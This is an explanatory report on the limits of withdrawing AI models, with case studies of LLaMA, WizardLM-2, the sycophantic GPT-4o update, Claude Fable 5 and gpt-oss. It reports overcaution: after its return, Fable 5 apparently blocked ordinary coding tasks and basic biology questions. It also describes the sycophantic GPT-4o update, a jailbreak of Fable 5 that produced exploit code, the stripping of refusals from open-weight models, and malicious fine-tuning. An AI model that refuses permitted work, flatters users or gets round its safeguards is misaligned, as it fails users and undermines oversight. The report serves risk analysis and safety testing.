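# AI risks that withdrawing a model cannot undo: released weights, extracted knowledge and distilled copies

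## What withdrawing an AI model can and cannot reach

Companies that develop artificial intelligence sometimes withdraw a model after releasing it, because of a fault or a government's objection, by switching it off or replacing it with an earlier version. This stops any harm the running model was causing, but it doesn't affect what has already left the developer's computers: a downloaded copy of the model, dangerous instructions that a user saved, a rival's model trained on the first one's answers, or the public knowledge that such a model is possible. How much a developer needs to check before a release depends a good deal on which of these the release might let out.

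### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and together they determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

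There are many ways to release a model, but two matter most here. A hosted model runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

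The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. The open-closed lag is the time between a hosted model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, put this lag at less than a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August, put it at several months.

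Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the usual layers. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Finally, it studies past usage for signs of misuse, and a developer that finds misuse can ban the account. Only the trained refusals are in the model's weights. The developer operates the other safeguards separately, so a person can run a downloaded copy without them.

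People can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods of fine-tuning a model to resist tampering. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight copies with the refusals stripped out, and found almost no guardrails left. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point described the benchmark in July 2026.

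### How a rollback works

A developer's servers determine which model answers each request to a hosted model. To roll a model back, the developer sets the servers to send requests to an earlier version or refuse them. OpenAI switched to an earlier version in April 2025, after an updated version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had begun to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff first edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) and then moved all traffic to the previous version in about 24 hours.

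Refusing all requests to a model is simpler. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and the company's API now returns an error message for any request to that model. Developers can also withhold a model from only some requests. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's servers pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to suspend it for nearly three weeks under a US government order.

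Shutdown is the least selective of several ways to restrict a deployed model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five groups: restricting particular users, capping how much people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and switching the model off. The approach comes from incident response in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues warned that these measures may break customers' products that run on the model, and said developers should arrange fallbacks in advance. They also worried that companies would be less willing to pull a model that many other products relied on. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could come to depend on either.

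### Why it appeals to developers who release often

The alternative to fixing problems after release is pre-release assurance, which means gathering evidence and argument beforehand that a model's risks are acceptable. This takes time, and developers release new or updated models so often that little is left for it. Anthropic's *Release notes* contain eleven entries for model launches between 5 February and 7 October 2026, about one every 24 days. The last four fell within little more than five weeks.

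The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used Claude to collect the testing times that companies and evaluators have published. The list has three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Twenty business days is four weeks. An evaluator who took that long over each Anthropic launch, one at a time, would on average still be busy with one model when the next came out. (Some of the eleven were smaller, cheaper models that may need less.)

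In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers complained that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they have to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Writing up the results is also slow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem a "fundamental mismatch" between how fast AI systems change and how rigorous safety cases have to be.

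So a quick way to withdraw a model is attractive, and not only because developers are in a hurry. Testing also misses problems. OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who first tried it seemed to like it. The company concluded that its evaluations would never catch everything and that some problems emerge only in real use. A model can also become more dangerous after release in ways that tests at launch would not have measured. O'Brien and colleagues note that this can happen when people connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it.

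Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it suspected that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, techniques for getting round safeguards. It therefore relied partly on monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this. Anthropic and outside testers had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch.

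Developers therefore need to be able to withdraw a hosted model, whatever else they do. But if they rely on withdrawal instead of running checks they would otherwise have run, they assume that they will still control whatever causes the harm. O'Brien and colleagues make part of this assumption explicit. Their measures work only while the organisation controls the model, and they exclude open-weight models from their framework.

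Controlling the model is not quite enough, though. In one of their own invented scenarios, a company's hosted model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company notices, cuts off all access, strengthens its defences, tests them and restores service. The company responds well, but nobody in the scenario recovers the rabies process that the model had already given out.

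### Four things that get away

Published weights effectively belong to everyone who has downloaded them. The developer can take down its own download page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to do the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this hinders casual misusers, but a motivated one can still find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites the French company Mistral, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to have no central control.

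Withdrawal is somewhat easier to enforce when the model is very large. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, takes at least eight high-end chips, or $200,000 of hardware. Models that big tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests releasing a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner. That should persuade ordinary users to switch, but anyone who wants the old model because it is less safe has no reason to.

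Developers have to take most precautions with weights before releasing them. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that copies nobody can recall lack the hazardous ability from the start. The institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though filtering at scale is expensive and error-prone.

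Before release, the developer can also try worst-case fine-tuning, which means deliberately training its own model towards misuse to estimate what others could make it do. It then has to judge the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Even a small marginal risk can matter, because a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

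If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could no more withdraw them than it could openly released weights. Theft could also be worse than open release, because hosted models are on average more capable than open-weight ones and a thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

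Hazardous information that a user has obtained from a model stays with that user after the model is withdrawn, even if no copy of the model has escaped, and the user can pass it on. The developer can close the account, block the same request from other people, search any conversations it has stored to find out what got out and to whom, and warn the authorities, but it cannot make the user forget. How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Instructions that any library would have supplied provide very little uplift. It also depends on how long the information stays dangerous. Knowledge of a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once people install the fix, whereas a method for making a pathogen continues to work.

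A rival developer may be collecting the model's answers in bulk for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Companies distil their own models to save money. Solaiman and colleagues mention that the full-size V3 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek requires about $256,000 worth of chips, while a small distilled version of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, can run on a personal computer. A rival that distils someone else's model has both the collected answers and the student's weights. The original developer can cut off accounts it suspects, limit how fast anyone can gather answers, and complain that the rival broke its terms of use. But switching off the original does not affect the student, which can run without it. If the rival publishes the student's weights, the abilities become available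 to everyone.

When a developer shows that a model can do something new, everyone watching, including competitors and governments, learns that it is possible and probably worth paying for. The developer can delay the announcement or keep its methods secret, but withdrawing the model after the announcement does not erase that knowledge. The amount of harm this causes is far less certain than with the other three. Open-weight models do match hosted ones within months, but that is equally consistent with demonstrations spurring imitators and with the imitators already developing similar models.

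### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People describe released weights, extracted knowledge and distilled copies as irreversible, which can mean that nobody can retrieve the copy, that nobody can remove the ability from those who have gained it, or that nobody can repair the harm. One of these can be true without the others.

If a model writes code that exploits a flaw in a widely used program and the code spreads, no one will ever collect all the copies. But the code stops working on users' machines once they install the fix, and a firm that was attacked earlier may be able to rebuild its systems from offline backups. Distillation can preserve a model's ability even when the original weights never left the developer's computers and there is no stray copy to retrieve. Even if the developer deletes the original model, the student model trained on its outputs still has the ability.

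Repair depends mostly on preparations outside the AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists offline backups against cyberattacks and vaccine stockpiles against biological attacks, and finds little evidence so far on how well such measures work where AI is involved. Some harms cannot be repaired even when the developer never loses control of the model. OpenAI described the GPT-4o update as capable of "urging impulsive actions". No copy was outside OpenAI's control, and the behaviour stopped when the company restored the old version. But the restoration could not undo any decisions users had already made that weekend with the update's encouragement, such as quitting a job.

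## Four attempts to take a model back, from LLaMA to Claude Fable 5

Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to withdraw a language model that people were already using. Meta and Microsoft tried to recall weights that strangers had downloaded, while OpenAI and Anthropic only had to change what their own and their partners' servers did. The Meta and Microsoft cases are older and matter less now that anyone can download far better models, but the obstacles those companies faced remain.

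### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case, giving those it approved a licence for non-commercial research. On 3 March, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Another user then proposed, on Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, that Meta add the link to save bandwidth.

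Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced openness and responsibility. It also sent takedown notices to Hugging Face, where users had posted copies, and one to GitHub over llama-dl, a short script that downloaded the files. Sites like these can delete a page when a company complains, but BitTorrent has no central operator to notify, so Meta could not stop the sharing there.

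For the same reason, there is no dependable count of the copies, but the projects people built give some idea of how far the weights spread. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook, and hobbyists were soon sharing compressed versions of the weights small enough for home computers. The same month a Stanford group spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, which followed instructions much as a chatbot does. Stanford had applied to Meta for the weights and received them, so Alpaca was not a product of the leak. It is often hard to tell whether other early LLaMA projects used leaked weights or got them with Meta's permission.

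Before releasing the models, Meta tested them for toxic language, social bias and false statements. Its paper on LLaMA reported that the larger models tended to produce more toxic text. But Meta hadn't trained the models to refuse anything. It relied on the application process to keep them away from people who might misuse them, and that process failed after a week. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that with so little protection Meta should have known the model would spread widely.

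By then the effort to take back the leaked LLaMA was nearly over. On 18 July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. Most people who wanted a Meta model no longer had a reason to look for the leaked one.

### WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft's case began with a deliberate release rather than a leak. On 15 April 2024, a group of its researchers published WizardLM-2, which they had made by fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. They posted a small version and a large one, promised a middle-sized one within days, and reported that the large version came close to the best hosted models of the time. About a day later, the weights were gone from the group's Hugging Face page. The researchers explained on X that they had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before any release. They apologised and said they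 would run the test and put the model back as soon as they could.

Other people had downloaded the files within a day, and they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported that month. Commercial services then began selling access to the large version. More than a year later, the official release had not returned, but OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, still listed the large version under Microsoft's name.

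Microsoft had weaker grounds than Meta to object to people sharing its model. Meta had given LLaMA to a limited group on restrictive terms, so it could complain that people who shared the files were breaking those terms. The WizardLM group had released both versions under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that the licensor cannot revoke and that lets anyone copy and redistribute the work, so people were allowed to put WizardLM-2 back online.

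It is also unclear what danger, if any, the withdrawal was meant to contain. The group had found a gap in its own procedure, but without the toxicity test it couldn't know whether the model was toxic.

In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, from Hugging Face without giving a reason. Other users put the model back up.

### GPT-4o, 2025

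OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 came from an update to a model that had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. The company had already made several such updates, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle.

The fault came from training. In one stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that this signal, along with other changes that had each looked like improvements, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

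OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, or flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting good results from the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' judgment. That is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, because the existing version of GPT-4o was working.

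The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took a day because they went slowly to keep the service stable. Some users had the update for up to five days, although its effect was milder for the last two.

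The update could validate people's doubts and fuel their anger, and it reached people who, according to OpenAI, were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI's remedies were for later releases. It added a sycophancy test, planned a trial phase that users could opt into, and decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention notifying the people the update had already advised or estimating how many had acted on its advice. It could perhaps have added a warning to the affected conversations, which would at least have reached people who were still deciding what to do.

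### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has the stronger safeguards, to the general public. It offered Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The timeline below uses US Eastern time. Much of the detail for 11 and 12 June comes from unnamed government and company sources quoted or paraphrased in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

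- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **11 June, evening:** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells administration officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning.
- **12 June, morning:** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and fail.
- **12 June, 1 p.m.:** The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
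- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls.
- **12 June, about 10 p.m.:** Users lose access to Fable 5.
- **26 June:** Lutnick lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the government that a company needs an export licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg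 report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, suspects that officials wanted to stop all use from the start and used export controls because they were the legal tool available.

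The shutdown was quick. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply at 9:58 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8. That was four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic had received the letter. Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The note-taking company Notion had disabled Fable 5 in its product by 11:04 p.m., according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

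### The argument over whether Fable 5 was dangerous

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, which saw a copy. This was a general reason for an export control and didn't identify a problem with Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, but understood from conversations with officials that the concern was a jailbreak.

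In the jailbreak Amazon reported, its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only out of caution. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

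Anthropic's argument is about marginal risk, and it looks strong for this one jailbreak. If eight other models could do the same thing, switching off Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. But the argument doesn't settle whether somebody could have found a worse jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, although no tester had done so yet. An administration official said that no other model reached the level of Mythos. On that view, the eight models were a poor comparison, because officials were worried about the other abilities that the safeguards blocked.

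The government has given few details about how it reached its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department. Yet Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required.

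The two sides also disagree about how the company behaved. People close to Anthropic say that it had told the government about the launch several times, and one told Freifeld that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release. A source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at the company, and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when officials first raised it. Some outsiders suspected that the government held a grudge, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing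 its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been out for only three days and every other Claude model stayed available, so most customers could easily switch back. Notion, for example, moved its customers' automated agents to Opus 4.8. Switching was harder for companies whose software picked up the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their systems for anything that might still be sending requests to Fable 5, and warned that even switching to Opus 4.8 might require a new compliance review. Foreign customers had an additional reason to worry. Ashish Tandon, who runs the software company Indusface, said in Quick Heal's *90 minutes to shutdown* that Indian businesses had learned that one foreign government's decision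 "had become their outage".

People who look for software flaws in order to fix them probably had the most to lose. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* later put the number of signatories at roughly 100. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while adversaries kept building their own. Scientific American reports that Mozilla had used the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. But that model had few restrictions, whereas Fable 5's safeguards already blocked much of this kind of work, so the loss of Mythos 5 must have mattered more to defenders than the loss of Fable 5.

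Some of the harm outlasted the suspension. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, feared that the order would put people off relying on American companies and push them towards Chinese ones. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning that autumn. In the prospectus for its public share offering, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company listed the suspension among the risks to its business and said that it could happen again.

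### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 came back first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off for the time being.

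For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the company expects that whatever gets through will be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

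The rest of the settlement was about later models. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, and promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fable 5 returned with one more filter in front of it, and nobody announced any change to the underlying model. Anthropic still offers it to paying subscribers alongside its successors, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan*.

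### How the four compare

| Model | Released | Problem found | Withdrawn | Still in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023, to approved researchers | 3 March 2023, when the leak appeared in public | Never; Meta sent takedown notices from March | The weights and models built on them |
| WizardLM-2 | 15 April 2024 | About a day later | About a day after release | The weights, which anyone may legally copy |
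| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 28–29 April | Advice that people had already taken |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 11 June, when Amazon reported the jailbreak | 12 June, until a phased return from 26 June | Answers that users had saved |

Microsoft was the quickest of the four to notice its mistake and act on it, but its model is still in circulation. OpenAI took about five days from starting the rollout to finishing the rollback, and nobody can use that version of GPT-4o any more. So the speed of response mattered much less than who held the weights. Speed did matter for the two hosted models, because every extra day meant more answers that nobody could take back. Fable 5's answers were also allegedly used to train Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

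"Problem found" covers very different discoveries. GPT-4o is the only case in which ordinary use revealed a fault that the developer's tests had missed. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by looking for one, the WizardLM group noticed a missing test, and with LLaMA the problem was the leak. We can't tell from these dates how long a developer would need to notice someone quietly misusing a model. Meta and Microsoft would have had particular trouble noticing, because people run downloaded weights on their own machines and the developer never sees the requests.

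Lutnick could get Fable 5 switched off worldwide with one letter because Anthropic and a few partners ran every copy. Whether or not export law covers published weights, a similar letter to Meta in March 2023 would not have stopped anyone from running LLaMA on a laptop.

Hosting also made it possible to reverse the withdrawal and repair the model's safeguards. If the government was wrong about Fable 5, its mistake deprived users of the model for less than three weeks, and when Anthropic had a better classifier, it could deploy it for every user at once. Microsoft could have run its toxicity test on WizardLM-2 the next morning and corrected whatever it found, but the copies people had already downloaded would not have changed.

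## Testing the worst case before publishing weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, about three months after rolling back the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released two models that it could not withdraw. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, the licence that Microsoft's researchers had chosen for WizardLM-2. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end chip. The smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. On several reasoning tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts gpt-oss-120b's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

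OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals or train the models directly for harm. So before the release, OpenAI's staff attacked the larger model the way they expected an outsider would.

### From counting refusals to worst-case fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of misuse by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the version the developer released. An attacker who has the weights can modify the model.

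Their alternative is worst-case fine-tuning, which they call malicious fine-tuning. It assumes that somebody will remove every safeguard, leaving the limits of the model's abilities as the only protection. To find those limits, the developer trains a private copy for misuse as hard as it can and measures what the copy can do. The developer then compares the copy with a hosted model whose danger it has already judged, and with the open-weight models that an attacker could download anyway. If the copy is weaker than the hosted model and not much better than the open ones, publishing the weights should change little.

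OpenAI judges danger by its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks that sets a "High" level of capability for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI systems that speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues did worst-case fine-tuning only for biology and cyberattacks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from High at AI research and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

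OpenAI imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods, so in one respect the simulated attacker was stronger than almost anyone outside the leading companies.

### How OpenAI trained the copies

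OpenAI first trained gpt-oss further until it refused almost no unsafe requests. This left the model's general abilities intact. OpenAI had expected both results from earlier work on other open-weight models. The team then made one copy for biology and another for cyberattacks.

OpenAI gave the biology copy a web browser because its earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. The team trained the copy on specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early trials the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols and trained the copy to spot them. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this training material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

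For the cyber copy, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. This copy had a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The main hosted comparison was o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from it by jailbreaking. The open-weight comparisons were three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI didn't train any of these for misuse. The biology tests also had scores from human experts, most of whom had PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience.

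### The scores

The table shows how the biology copy did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Copy against experts | Copy against o3 | Copy against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
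| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The expert benchmarks were calculated differently, so they are not directly comparable. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, while the 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is a score that only about one expert in five beat. On the tacit knowledge test, only about one expert in five scored above 63%, and OpenAI says every model it tested did.

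SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the copy scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Training gpt-oss for cyberattacks barely helped. On professional-level challenges, the cyber copy finished three points behind o3, and its small gain over the ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on OpenAI's simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures had little to do with security and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but that needing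 so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the specially trained copies were below the High threshold. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, though it might add a little.

The second conclusion seems weaker than the first. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open-weight models even before the extra training. Biologists had written that test from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so it was perhaps the hardest of the four to pass by recalling published text. The comparison group also changed during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and gpt-oss stood out less next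 to them even though it had not become any safer. In OpenAI's favour, the rivals might also have scored higher after training for misuse, which would make the true gap smaller than the measured one.

### The outside reviewers and the unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a practice run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

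METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of those 17 and partly addressed a ninth. Some of these changes improved the tests considerably. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

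METR's main remaining concern was where the High threshold begins. It pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Whether o3 counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test of finding errors in protocols, and so did the classification of gpt-oss, which OpenAI was judging partly by comparison with o3. (OpenAI later found that o3 also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench.) One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, replying that removing it would leave a major gap.

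METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it decides "through a holistic process", weighing test results along with threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them.

Outsiders can reconstruct OpenAI's decision rule only roughly. The company would publish if the worst-case copies stayed below High and the release did not significantly advance open-weight models in biology, but outsiders don't know what score counts as High or how large an advance counts as significant. Another developer could therefore copy most of OpenAI's tests and still not know which results should prevent publication, and readers of the results can't tell how close OpenAI came to withholding gpt-oss.

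### How small additions accumulate

OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would advance the open-weight frontier. This is a question about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little once the weights were out.

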